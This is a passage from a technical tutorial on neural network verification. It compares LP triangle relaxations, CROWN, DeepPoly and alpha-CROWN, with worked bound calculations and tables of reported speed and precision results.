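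A pre-activation range that is too wide keeps the bound sound but makes it looser. If the input box shrinks to [−1/4, 1/4] in each input, the true range of f becomes [0, 1/4] and the pre-activations range over [−1/2, 1/2]. With ranges recomputed for the new box, the LP gives an upper bound of 1/2, twice the true maximum. With the old ranges of [−2, 2], it still gives 2, eight times the true maximum. The LP includes the smaller box as a constraint, but the chords stay the same unless the verifier recomputes l and u.

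Loose ranges also affect later layers. Suppose a second hidden layer has a neuron with pre-activation f − 1/2. Its true range is [−0.5, 0.5], but the LP gives [−0.5, 1.5] and interval arithmetic gives [−1.5, 4.5]. The areas of the three triangles are 0.125, 0.375 and 3.375, a ratio of 1 to 3 to 27. Any error in this neuron's activation then enters the ranges of the neurons after it. Salman and colleagues list this accumulation as one reason LP bounds become loose in deep networks.

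### Computing the ranges with more linear programs

The verifier can use LPs to tighten the pre-activation ranges that determine the chords. For a neuron in a later layer, it takes the LP for the layers before it and minimises and maximises the neuron's pre-activation instead of the output. It works from the first layer to the last, so that each LP can use the improved ranges of earlier layers. The first layer needs no LPs, because interval arithmetic is already exact for an affine function on a box.

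Ehlers used a variant of this procedure in a verifier called Planet. Planet computes initial ranges with interval arithmetic, solves two LPs for every node, rebuilds the LP with the new ranges and repeats. It stops when the ranges change by less than 1.0 in total over a round. For very large networks, it also stops after 5,000 updates if every node has been updated at least three times.

Repeating the process helps only because Planet searches for a counterexample, so it adds to the LP the requirement that the output violate the property. This requirement can narrow the ranges in every layer. Without it, one pass from front to back would give all the available tightening, because Mao and colleagues prove that, in relaxations that treat one layer at a time, the relaxation's constraints on later layers never rule out values in earlier ones.

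In the running example, a search for an input with f ≤ 1/2 adds the constraint a1 + a2 − x1 ≤ 1/2. Because the LP is exact from below, this constraint confines x1 and x2 to [−1/2, 1/2] and narrows both pre-activation ranges from [−2, 2] to [−1, 1]. The new ranges hold only for inputs with f ≤ 1/2, but those are the only inputs the search has to cover. If the LP ever has no solution, no counterexample exists and the property holds.

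Ehlers tested the constraints on 500 problems about whether two vehicles on curved paths would collide. The optimiser Gurobi and the logic solver Yices were too slow to be practical on their own. Both became much faster when Ehlers added the linear constraints from Planet, and Gurobi then beat Planet on most problems. Planet spent most of its time solving LPs. On a digit classifier with 1,341 nodes, Planet took 1 minute 47 seconds to prove that changing most pixels of a "3" by up to 8% could not make the classifier label it a "4". At 12%, Planet had produced no answer after four hours. These times include Planet's search through on/off combinations.

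Computing the ranges takes far more LPs than computing the final bounds. For a classifier with ten labels, the final bounds need only nine LPs per image. Lastruccio and colleagues count two LPs per neuron for the ranges, or 20,000 for a network with 10,000 neurons. A verifier can skip these LPs for the first layer and for any neuron that interval arithmetic shows to be stable, but in a large network thousands of unstable neurons may remain.

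Salman and colleagues estimated that each LP takes 10 seconds for a network of this size. With their rough count of one LP per neuron, a single image would take about 28 hours and ten images about 11 days. Solving for both the lower and upper bound of each neuron would double these times. Each LP also takes longer in wider and deeper networks, and for neurons in later layers, because it has more variables and constraints. The LPs within a layer don't depend on each other, so they could run them in parallel on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. Their experiments needed about 100 million LPs in total.

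A verifier can avoid most of this computation by taking the ranges from a faster method and solving only the final LPs. The bounds remain sound, but the chords are higher wherever the faster method gives wider ranges. Salman and colleagues included this shortcut in their experiments to measure how much precision the full set of LPs adds.

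## DeepPoly and CROWN: one line above, one line below

The LP over triangles is slow because the solver has to handle two lower constraints, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, at once for every unstable neuron. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) keep the chord above the ReLU but only one line below it. This relaxation is looser, but a verifier can compute its bounds with matrix products alone.

### Why a single lower line removes the solver

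In the running example, f(x) = a1 + a2 − x1, both activations have positive coefficients. A lower bound on f therefore needs a lower bound on each of them, and the triangle offers two. The four combinations are:

| Bound used for a1 | Bound used for a2 | Resulting lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −x1 |
| z1 | 0 | x2 |
| 0 | z2 | −x2 |
| z1 | z2 | x1 |

The pointwise maximum of these four functions is max(|x1|, |x2|), which is f itself, and its minimum is 0. But each function alone falls to −1 somewhere in the box. To obtain the bound 0, a verifier has to minimise the maximum of all four, which requires solving an LP.

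If a neuron's formula has p positive coefficients on unstable ReLUs, keeping two lower lines per ReLU would produce 2^p lower bounds for that neuron. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), which introduced DeepPoly, gives this growth as the reason for keeping only one lower line.

With only one lower line per ReLU, there is only one way to combine the lines into a lower bound on the output. That bound is a linear function of the inputs, so its minimum over a box has a closed form. An LP over the same pairs of lines would give the same answer, as long as the ReLUs' input ranges also come from this procedure. Once a layer's pre-activations are fixed, each activation can move between its two lines independently of the others, so the LP's optimum places each one on the same line that the formula uses. All the extra looseness relative to an LP with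 both lower constraints comes from dropping one of them.

### Back-substitution step by step

The lower line has the form a ≥ αz, with α between 0 and 1. Every such line is valid because it is a weighted average of a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. The upper line is the chord, a ≤ sz + t, with slope s = u/(u − l) and intercept t = −lu/(u − l). For a stable neuron, the two lines are the same, either a = z or a = 0.

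Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, present CROWN as two alternating steps. To bound an output from below, the verifier maintains an inequality

output ≥ Aa + d,

where a holds the activations of the current layer, A is a row of coefficients and d is a constant. At the start, A and d are the weights and bias of the last affine layer. The verifier then works backwards:

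1. **ReLU layer.** If the coefficient A_i is positive, replace a_i by its lower line, α_i z_i. If A_i is negative, replace a_i by its chord, s_i z_i + t_i, because multiplying by a negative number turns an upper bound into a lower one. Add the constants to d.
2. **Affine layer.** Substitute z = Wa′ + b, where a′ holds the activations of the layer before. The row A becomes AW, and d grows by Ab. This step loses nothing.
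3. **Inputs.** Repeat until only the inputs remain. Over a box with centre c and radius r, the minimum of Ax + d is Ac − |A|r + d.

The upper bound uses the opposite line in each case and adds |A|r at the end. The paper that introduced CROWN, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), gives a corresponding closed form for other input sets. For example, if the input may move by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, then ε times the Euclidean length of A replaces |A|r.

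For the upper bound in the running example, back-substitution adds the same two chords as the LP and cancels the x1 terms, so the result is again 2. The lower bound depends on the two slopes:

f ≥ α1 z1 + α2 z2 − x1 = (α1 + α2 − 1)x1 + (α1 − α2)x2.

Its minimum over the box is −|α1 + α2 − 1| − |α1 − α2|. This equals −1 whenever each α is 0 or 1. Only the slopes α1 = α2 = 1/2 give 0, which is exact.

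The cancellation happens only if the verifier substitutes all the way back to the inputs before it uses any ranges. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose first hidden layer consists of the same two neurons. A neuron in its second layer computes a1 + a2. Adding the ranges of the activations gives an upper limit of 4, while back-substitution gives x1 + 2, which is at most 3. (The true maximum is 2.)

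In the example, the verifier must prove that one output always exceeds the other. Bounding the outputs separately gives the ranges [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], which overlap and so don't prove the property. If the verifier instead treats the difference of the outputs as one more affine layer and back-substitutes from there, a neuron that contributes equally to both outputs cancels out. The difference then lies in [1, 4], so it is always positive and the property holds.

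### Lower lines parallel to the chord

Earlier fast methods set α = s, which makes the lower line parallel to the chord. Fast-Lin (Weng et al., 2018) uses this lower line with back-substitution. Wong and Kolter (2018) derived the same bounds from the dual of the triangle LP. Every feasible point of the dual gives a valid bound, so they could choose one with a formula instead of searching for the best one.

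DeepZ, from Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, works forwards. It writes each neuron as a linear function of the inputs and of extra noise variables, each between −1 and 1. An unstable ReLU introduces a new noise variable e and becomes

a = sz + t/2 + (t/2)e.

As e goes from −1 to 1, the activation moves from the line sz to the chord. In the running example, s = 1/2 and t = 1, so the output is 1 + (e1 + e2)/2 and its range is [0, 2]. The two lines must be parallel in this representation because the noise term has the same size at every z. According to Singh and colleagues, DeepZ and Fast-Lin are equally precise on feedforward ReLU networks.

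Parallel lines also reduce computation. The upper and lower bounds on an output then have the same coefficients at every layer and differ only in their constants, so a single backward pass can compute both.

### Choosing the lower line by area

DeepPoly and CROWN give up the parallel lines and choose α = 0 or α = 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lower line and the chord. That area has three parts. The triangle between the chord and the ReLU contributes |l|u/2. To the left of zero, the lower line drops to −α|l| while the ReLU stays at 0, which adds αl²/2. To the right of zero, the line rises to αu while the ReLU rises to u, which adds (1 − α)u²/2. The total is

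|l|u/2 + αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2.

This expression is linear in α, so its minimum over [0, 1] is at an endpoint. The area is u(u − l)/2 for α = 0 and |l|(u − l)/2 for α = 1. Minimizing it therefore gives the rule already stated for a single lower line, with α = 1 if u exceeds |l| and α = 0 if u is less than |l|. The parallel line leaves an area of |l|u, twice that of the triangle relaxation.

The rule for choosing α greatly affects the area of the relaxation when the input range is lopsided. On [−18, 2], the area is 20 for α = 0, 36 for the parallel line and 180 for α = 1, compared with 18 for the triangle. On the symmetric range [−2, 2], the area is 4 for every α between 0 and 1, but the bound on f in the running example ranges from −1 to 0 depending on α.

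Nor is a strictly smaller area always better. If x1 may go up to 2 in the running example, both pre-activations range over [−2, 3]. The area is 5 for α = 1, 6 for the parallel slope of 3/5, and 6.25 for α = 1/2. The lower bounds on f are −1, −0.2 and 0, so the order is exactly reversed. On other boxes the area rule wins:

| Input box | Range of z1 and z2 | True minimum of f | Bound with the area rule | Bound with the parallel slope |
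|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 in [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| x1 in [−1, 2], x2 in [−1, 1] | [−2, 3] | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |
| x1 in [0.2, 1], x2 in [−0.4, 0.4] | [−0.2, 1.4] | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

The area sums a neuron's error over its whole input range, weighting every z equally. But the output bound depends on the errors at a single input, where the final linear function is smallest, and on whether the slopes of different neurons cancel.

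A poor lower line also loosens the bounds in later layers. Suppose again that a neuron in a second hidden layer has pre-activation f − 1/2. With the parallel slope, its range is [−0.5, 1.5], the same as from the LP. With the area rule, its range is [−1.5, 1.5], and the area of its triangle grows from 0.375 to 1.125. The looser lower bound raises the chord, so the next layer's upper bounds loosen as well.

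For given ranges, no choice of α can give tighter bounds than the triangle LP, since the line αz follows from constraints that the triangle already contains. Salman and colleagues extended this limit to all methods that relax one neuron at a time. A verifier can still search for better slopes within this limit. α-CROWN does so by gradient descent, and *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepPoly as α-CROWN with zero tuning steps.

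### One relaxation from two research groups

The two groups found this relaxation independently, and neither paper cites the other. Zhang and colleagues started from Fast-Lin and let the upper and lower slopes differ. Singh and colleagues started from abstract interpretation, a theory for analysing programs by tracking sets of possible values. In their formulation, each neuron has two linear constraints and two constants, and each layer has a "transformer" that computes them from those of earlier layers.

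For ReLU networks, DeepPoly and CROWN use the same chord, area rule and substitution. They differ at a tie, where u = |l|, because CROWN takes α = 1 and DeepPoly takes α = 0. In the running example, this changes the linear lower bound from x1 to −x1, but the minimum is −1 in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues also treat several kinds of input ball and allow quadratic bounds on the activation functions, while Singh and colleagues treat max-pooling and adjust their bounds for rounding error. Both extend the method to sigmoid and tanh, which they bound with tangents and chords.

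Singh and colleagues fix a radius ε and count the images they can prove robust, while Zhang and colleagues look for the largest ε at which the proof still succeeds. They find it by binary search, recomputing every neuron's range at each step because the lines change with ε.

### Cost in layers and neurons

Back-substitution from one output takes little compute. Li and colleagues compare it to the backward pass that computes a gradient, with a linear relaxation at each node in place of a derivative. In a network with L layers of n neurons, each of the L steps multiplies a row of n coefficients by an n × n matrix, so the pass takes on the order of n²L operations.

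Most of the computation goes into finding the ranges. The lines at a neuron depend on l and u, and the method gets the tightest values for these by back-substituting from that neuron too. The verifier therefore goes through the network from front to back, and at layer k it runs a backward pass through the k layers up to that point for all n neurons at once. This takes about kn³ operations. Summed over the L layers, the total is on the order of n³L², as Zhang and colleagues report. That is nL times as many operations as running the network on one input, or roughly one run per neuron.

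Singh and colleagues describe two ways to save time by giving up some precision. The verifier can back-substitute fully for only some neurons, or it can stop at an intermediate layer and insert that layer's ranges. CROWN-IBP takes this trade-off furthest. It uses interval arithmetic to compute the ranges inside the network, so it back-substitutes only from the output.

As with the LPs for ranges, the verifier loses no precision by skipping the backward pass for any neuron that interval arithmetic shows to be stable.

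### The original experiments

Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin on 100 test images per dataset, using one core of a 2.0 GHz server processor. For each image they picked a wrong label at random and computed the largest radius at which they could prove that the network would not switch to it. These are the averages when every pixel may change by up to the radius:

| Network | Radius, Fast-Lin | Radius, CROWN | Time, Fast-Lin | Time, CROWN |
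|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 1.5 s | 3.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 9.0 s | 16.7 s |

The proved radius grew by 21% and 26%, and the time roughly doubled, probably because CROWN's upper and lower bounds no longer share their coefficients, so each needs its own pass.

CROWN took 49 seconds per image on a CIFAR-10 network with more than 10,000 neurons. Salman and colleagues estimated that solving one LP per neuron would take 28 hours, about 2,000 times as long, although the machines differed.

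Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on the first 100 test images of each dataset, leaving out those that the network misclassified. On fully connected networks, DeepPoly was more precise and faster than DeepZ. At ε = 0.01 on MNIST, it proved 69% of images robust for a nine-layer network with 1,810 hidden neurons, against 46% for DeepZ. For a four-layer network with 4,106 hidden neurons, DeepPoly proved 79% and DeepZ 58%. DeepPoly was up to four times faster on the nine-layer network. It also left fewer neurons unstable, because tighter ranges determine the sign of more pre-activations.

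On large convolutional networks the advantage was smaller and the order of the times reversed. These networks had gone through DiffAI, a form of certified training:

| Network | Hidden neurons | ε | Proved, DeepZ | Proved, DeepPoly | Time, DeepZ | Time, DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
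| MNIST | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

DeepZ is one point ahead of DeepPoly in the second row, although Singh and colleagues write that DeepPoly is always more precise than its competitors. DeepZ was also slightly ahead on a smaller DiffAI-trained MNIST network at radii up to 0.10, but at 0.12 it fell behind, with 53% to DeepPoly's 70%. So choosing the smallest area per neuron is sometimes less precise than using parallel lines on trained networks too. DeepPoly's advantage was largest at large radii.

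DeepPoly took 3 to 10 times as long as DeepZ in this table. A convolutional neuron depends on only a small window of the layer before it, and Singh and colleagues explain that DeepZ's forward representation made better use of the resulting zeros.

In their last experiment, they took an image of a "3", let every pixel change by up to 0.001, and then rotated it by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. A single box around all the rotated images was too large for a proof, so they cut the angles into 220 intervals of half a degree, enclosed the images from each interval in a box, and ran DeepPoly on every box. All 220 proofs succeeded. Computing the boxes took two and a half minutes, and the proofs took another five and a half, or 1.5 seconds each.

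### GPU implementations up to 2026

Back-substitution consists almost entirely of matrix products, which suits graphics processors (GPUs). *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) presented GPUPoly, which is as precise as DeepPoly and faster on most networks. GPUPoly uses the shortcut for stable neurons. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses the library auto_LiRPA for back-substitution on GPUs.

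For convolutional networks, much of the remaining computation goes to keeping track of zero coefficients. If two successive convolutions each read windows of three neurons, an output depends on only five inputs after back-substitution, and all its other coefficients are zero. A convolution applies the same few weights at every position, so the verifier can store one set of coefficients for all positions until it reaches the first unstable ReLU layer, where each neuron has its own slope. It then needs a separate set for each position, which means 1,024 times as many coefficients for a 32 × 32 feature map.

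*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, November 2026) presents Scepter, which takes this bookkeeping out of the analysis. The network's architecture determines which coefficients can be nonzero, regardless of the weights or the input box. Scepter works out this pattern once, generates a program for that architecture, and reuses the program for every later box. The bounds are unchanged apart from rounding.

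On an Nvidia A100 GPU, Scepter ran DeepPoly an average of 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA and 6.6 times as fast as GPUPoly. Each average covers only the networks that both systems could finish. Scepter was 8.5 times as fast as auto_LiRPA on networks with fewer than 10,000 neurons, but only about twice as fast on those with 100,000 to a million. On CPUs, Scepter was 87 times as fast as ERAN, a CPU implementation of DeepPoly.

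Scepter also completed the DeepPoly analysis of two image classifiers, ResNet50 with 2.9 million neurons and VGG-16 with 13.6 million, within a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. None of the other DeepPoly implementations completed either one, and the largest network any of them completed had about 968,000 neurons. VGG-16 has about 150 times as many neurons as the largest network in the 2019 experiments.

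For small networks, the number of boxes processed per second is more informative. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues took 80 stability properties of a neural controller for a quadrotor drone and split the input box repeatedly until DeepPoly's bounds were tight enough. With Scepter computing the bounds, this procedure processed a median of 6.3 million boxes per second and solved all 80 properties within 19 seconds. With auto_LiRPA, it solved only 12 within the 25-second limit.

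Doing without a solver also makes it easier to prove bounds for networks whose weights are secret. PANDA, a system built by Zhong and colleagues, runs CROWN and then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic certificate that shows the bounds are correct and reveals nothing else about the weights. The proof has to cover little more than matrix products and a check that each pair of lines encloses the activation function. For networks with more than 2.9 million parameters, PANDA took 5 minutes to generate a proof and 10 seconds to check it.

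## α-CROWN: optimised slopes and recomputed ranges

DeepPoly and CROWN choose the lower line of an unstable ReLU from that neuron's range alone. In the running example this gives a lower bound of −1, although slopes of 1/2 would give the exact value, 0. α-CROWN instead optimises the slopes to tighten the final bound. *Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) did this for one neuron's bound at a time. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the version that verifiers now use, which tunes all the slopes together on a GPU.

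### Gradient ascent on the bound

Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a sound lower line a ≥ αz, so the output bound holds for any combination of slopes. To find a good combination for a lower bound, α-CROWN searches for

max over α of [ min over x in the box of L(x, α) ],

where L is the linear function of the inputs that back-substitution produces. The inner minimum has a closed form, so only the slopes need a search. (The formula in Xu and colleagues' paper has the outer maximum and minimum interchanged, which would select the loosest bounds.)

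The search method is projected gradient ascent, which repeats three steps:

1. Back-substitute with the current slopes and compute the bound.
2. Compute the derivative of the bound with respect to each slope, and move the slopes a small distance in the direction that raises the bound.
3. Move any slope that has left [0, 1] back to the nearer endpoint.

In the running example, the lower bound on f is −|α1 + α2 − 1| − |α1 − α2|. CROWN's slopes are α1 = α2 = 1, which give the linear function x1 and the bound −1. This function reaches its minimum at x1 = −1, and if x2 = 0, both pre-activations are −1. The derivative of L with respect to each slope is therefore −1 at that input, so a gradient step lowers both slopes equally. Lowering both by a small δ raises the bound by 2δ, while lowering only one leaves it at −1. With a step size of 1/4, both slopes move to 3/4 and then to 1/2, and the bound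 rises from −1 to −1/2 to 0.

All three bounds are sound, so the verifier can stop after any step, for example as soon as the bound proves the property. Larger steps can overshoot. With a step size of 0.3, the slopes go from 1 to 0.7 to 0.4 and then back to 0.7. To handle this, a verifier can shrink the steps over time and keep the best bound it has found.

With one hidden layer, the bound is a concave function of the slopes, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. Lyu and colleagues prove that with more layers the problem is generally non-convex. The search may then end at a local optimum, which makes the bound looser than necessary but still sound.

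The slopes can also affect upper bounds, because back-substitution for an upper bound uses the lower line wherever a coefficient is negative. In the running example both coefficients are positive, so the upper bound on f is 2 whatever the slopes are. Deeper networks usually have coefficients of both signs. The best slopes for the upper bound generally differ from those for the lower bound, so LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, run a separate search for each bound.

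### The same bound as the triangle LP when ranges are fixed

The line a ≥ αz is a weighted average of the constraints a ≥ z, with weight α, and a ≥ 0, with weight 1 − α. An LP's dual problem is to find the weights on its constraints that prove the best possible bound, which equals the LP's optimum. Tuning α amounts to solving this dual. In the running example, the two constraints had equal weight in the proof that the LP's minimum is 0, which corresponds to slopes of 1/2.

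Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Beta-CROWN* that if the ranges are fixed and the slopes are optimal, α-CROWN's bound equals the optimum of the triangle LP. Their theorem also covers the constraints that a verifier adds when it splits a problem into cases.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a single layer, the best slopes give the exact minimum of any weighted sum of the activations over the box of input ranges. Any error left in that layer therefore comes from the box, which contains combinations of pre-activations that the network cannot produce. The slack in the running example's upper bound of 2 also comes from the box, so better slopes cannot remove it. A later method, SDP-CROWN, replaces the box with a different set.

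### How a loose inner range spreads

Suppose a second hidden layer contains the neuron ReLU(f − 1). Since f never exceeds 1, the neuron's true output is always 0. The upper bound that a verifier computes for it depends on how it obtained the range of f − 1:

- Interval arithmetic gives f − 1 the range [−2, 4], so the neuron's output is at most 4.
- Back-substitution with the same range uses the chord 2(z + 2)/3. It also finds that f is at most 2, so z is at most 1, where the chord has height 2.
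- If the verifier first recomputes the range by back-substitution with slopes of 1/2, it obtains [−1, 1]. The chord is then (z + 1)/2, and the output is at most 1.

In the second calculation, the verifier could limit z to 1 with the information it has, but it still uses a chord built for values up to 4. Recomputing the range lets it build the chord from the tighter limit. An exact upper bound of 1 on f would give the range [−1, 0], which shows that the neuron is always off and needs no relaxation.

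The loose bound on f also affects the next layer. A neuron there with pre-activation ReLU(f − 1) − 1/2 is always off too, because its pre-activation is always −1/2. But the three calculations above give upper bounds of 3.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so in each case the verifier has to treat this neuron as unstable and relax it as well. With a lower bound of −1/2, the triangles have areas of 0.875, 0.375 and 0.125.

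### Optimising the slopes behind the ranges

Plain CROWN would not find the range [−1, 1]. Its lower bound on f is −1, so its range for f − 1 is [−2, 1]. For ReLU(f − 1) alone this makes no difference, because either chord has height 1 at z = 1. It does matter if the output also depends on f in another way, as in

y = ReLU(f − 1) − f/2,

whose true maximum is 0. With the range [−2, 1], the chord gives y ≤ (f + 1)/3 − f/2 = 1/3 − f/6. CROWN's slopes allow f to fall to −1, so its upper bound on y is 1/2. Optimising the slopes in the final pass raises the lower bound on f to 0 and brings the upper bound on y down to 1/3, the same as an LP with this range. If the verifier also optimises the slopes in the earlier pass that computed the range, the range narrows to [−1, 1]. The chord is then f/2, which cancels −f/2, and the bound is exactly 0.

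The next table compares four ranges, with the best slopes in the final pass each time:

| Source of the range | Range of f − 1 | Upper bound on ReLU(f − 1) | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−2, 4] | 2 | 1 |
| CROWN | [−2, 1] | 1 | 1/3 |
| Optimised slopes | [−1, 1] | 1 | 0 |
| Exact range | [−1, 0] | 0 | 0 |

α-CROWN can tune both groups of slopes in one search. The final bound depends on the chords, the chords depend on the ranges, and the ranges depend on the slopes in the passes that computed them. The gradient of the final bound therefore covers the earlier slopes as well, and the verifier recomputes the ranges at every step. An LP solver cannot do this. The chord inequality a(u − l) ≤ u(z − l) multiplies l and u by the LP's variables, so it stops being linear when l and u are unknowns.

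Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a run of 200 steps. An LP using CROWN's ranges gave a much tighter bound than CROWN itself, but α-CROWN's bound soon became tighter than the LP's. A new LP using α-CROWN's optimised ranges was slightly tighter still.

α-CROWN's advantage is over LPs whose ranges came from a weaker method. It cannot beat the slower procedure that solves two LPs for every neuron's range. For each neuron, the best slopes can only match the LP, and any range that is wider than the LP's enlarges the triangles in later layers. In the running example, LPs for the range of f − 1 would also give [−1, 1]. α-CROWN approximates the result of all those LPs without solving any of them.

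The joint search optimises only the final bound, so it may widen an inner range when that helps at the current step, which can make more neurons unstable. Luna, the program by LeCates and Wu, prevents this by storing the tightest value found so far for each end of each range and never using a looser one. This is sound because both the stored value and the new one are sound. Luna ignores this rule when computing the gradient, because otherwise the slopes behind a temporarily loose range would have a gradient of zero and the search could never improve them.

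### The number of slopes and the cost of each step

Neurons in the same layer often need different slopes in the layers before them. Consider three neurons with these pre-activations, each of which has a true minimum of 0:

| Pre-activation | Slopes that give the exact minimum | Lower bound with slopes of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 + a2 | 0 and 0 | −1 |
| a1 + a2 − x1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 |
| a1 + a2 − 2x1 | 1 and 1 | −1 |

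No single pair of slopes is exact for all three. CROWN uses the same lines for every neuron's bound, and Lyu and colleagues improve on it by dropping this restriction. But they also found that with separate lines, moving a line closer to the ReLU sometimes loosens a bound, which never happens with shared lines.

Separate slopes take a lot of memory because the lower and upper ends of each neuron's range each need a slope for every unstable neuron in the earlier layers. For L layers of d neurons, Wang and colleagues put the total on the order of L²d². With three hidden layers of 1,000 unstable neurons each, the ranges alone would need 6 million slopes. Wang and colleagues therefore let all neurons in a layer share one set, which reduces the order to L²d and this example to 6,000 slopes. Sharing makes the ranges looser wherever neurons need different slopes, as in the table.

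Optimising the ranges also takes time, because each step repeats the whole CROWN computation. According to Le and colleagues, T steps add T full backward passes. If the verifier computes the ranges once and tunes only the slopes in the final pass, each step needs one back-substitution from the output instead of one from every neuron. But the bound can then be no better than the one an LP gives with those ranges.

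### Measured gains over CROWN and linear programs

Lyu and colleagues compared their optimised slopes with CROWN and with LPs that also recomputed every range. They measured the largest change per pixel for which each method could prove that an MNIST classifier keeps its label. The optimised slopes and the LPs both ran on one CPU:

| Network | Radius, CROWN | Radius, optimised slopes | Radius, LPs | Time per image, optimised slopes | Time per image, LPs |
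|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 20 neurons | 0.0261 | 0.0278 | 0.0287 | 1.3 s | 12 s |
| 20 layers of 20 neurons | 0.0183 | 0.0240 | 0.0245 | 43 s | 199 s |
| 5 layers of 100 neurons | 0.0261 | 0.0276 | 0.0278 | 10 s | 446 s |
| 7 layers of 100 neurons | 0.0241 | 0.0258 | no result | 45 s | over 10,000 s |

Optimising the slopes enlarged the radius by 6% to 7% on the shallower networks and by 31% on the 20-layer network, as expected if loose ranges compound with depth. Where the LPs finished, optimising the slopes achieved between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the LPs' improvement over CROWN.

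The LPs were too slow to use on CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer. The gains over CROWN on these networks were 4%, 1% and 9% for four, six and eight layers. Lyu and colleagues optimised the neurons in groups to save time, which may partly explain why the gains were smaller.

Xu and colleagues measured how much the optimised slopes speed up branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one. Their test networks for CIFAR-10 had between 3,172 and 6,244 ReLUs, and each property had a limit of one hour. These are the average times in seconds:

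| Bounding method | Base network, easy properties | Base network, hard properties | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP solver | 522 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Back-substitution with fixed slopes, many cases at once | 587 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Optimised slopes, one case at a time | 94 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| Optimised slopes, many cases at once | 12 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

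With fixed slopes, back-substitution needed far less computation per bound than the LP solver but was slightly slower overall, because the bounds were so loose that splitting did little to improve them. Optimising the slopes made the method 2 to 10 times as fast as the LP solver, even without running cases in parallel. The verifier used 100 gradient steps for the first bound and 10 for each later case. Part of the advantage comes from the hardware, since the LP solver used one CPU core and the other methods also had a GPU. But Xu and colleagues report that even on a single CPU core, their complete method was significantly faster than the LP baseline.

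For small networks, computing inner ranges more precisely than α-CROWN does can be worth the time. On fully connected MNIST networks, Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the time budget on mixed-integer programs for some inner ranges before splitting any cases, and found that this helped. A mixed-integer program can find the exact upper bound of 1 on f, which proves that ReLU(f − 1) is always off.

### Implementations in 2026

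α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2026 verification competition, optimises the inner ranges and the final bound together. According to Ladner and colleagues, it also passes α-CROWN's ranges to a mixed-integer program for smaller networks. It runs α-CROWN through the Python library auto_LiRPA, as does the verifier NeuralSAT. Luna is the first implementation in C++, which makes it easier to build into verifiers that are not written in Python.

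LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 sets of problems from the 2025 competition, running each tool for 20 gradient steps. Both tools finished every problem on an Nvidia A100 GPU. Luna's average output ranges were narrower on six sets, equal on four and slightly wider on one. The largest difference was about 10%, on networks that approximate a controller. On some ACAS Xu properties with very small margins, the tools ended at different local optima, although both ran the same algorithm.

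Luna was 1.5 to 3.8 times as fast as auto_LiRPA on the GPU. For small networks, much of this difference is start-up time, which is about 0.5 seconds for Luna and 4.8 seconds for auto_LiRPA. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, Luna averaged 13 seconds and auto_LiRPA 25 seconds, so start-up accounts for only about a third of the gap. On CPUs with a limit of 300 seconds, Luna finished 170 of the 200 problems in that set and auto_LiRPA finished 100.

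Optimised slopes also work for activation functions other than the ReLU, if the verifier can find a sound line for every slope it tries. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) finds these lines by shifting. For an activation function σ and a slope m, it sets the upper line's intercept to the maximum of σ(z) − mz over the input range, and the lower line's intercept to the minimum. If these values have no simple formula, the method first encloses σ between piecewise linear functions, which it needs to do only once, before the search. The method covers functions such as GELU, which many language models use, and it verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods.

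## The 22 CPU-year test of single-neuron relaxations

α-CROWN approximates what linear programs give when they compute every neuron's range, and no method that relaxes one ReLU at a time can do better than those LPs. In 2019, a year before α-CROWN, it was unclear how much this limit mattered. Fast verifiers left many images undecided, either because they solved the relaxed problem only approximately or because the relaxed problem was itself too loose. Salman and colleagues separated the two explanations by solving the relaxed problem exactly, in an experiment that took more than 22 CPU-years.

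### One limit for primal and dual methods

The framework covers every relaxation that keeps affine layers exact and encloses each activation function between a convex function below and a concave function above. These include the parallel lines of Fast-Lin and DeepZ, the two lines of CROWN and DeepPoly, and the triangle. The triangle is the tightest such relaxation of a ReLU, so the framework's best bound comes from solving an LP over triangles whose input ranges were also computed with LPs.

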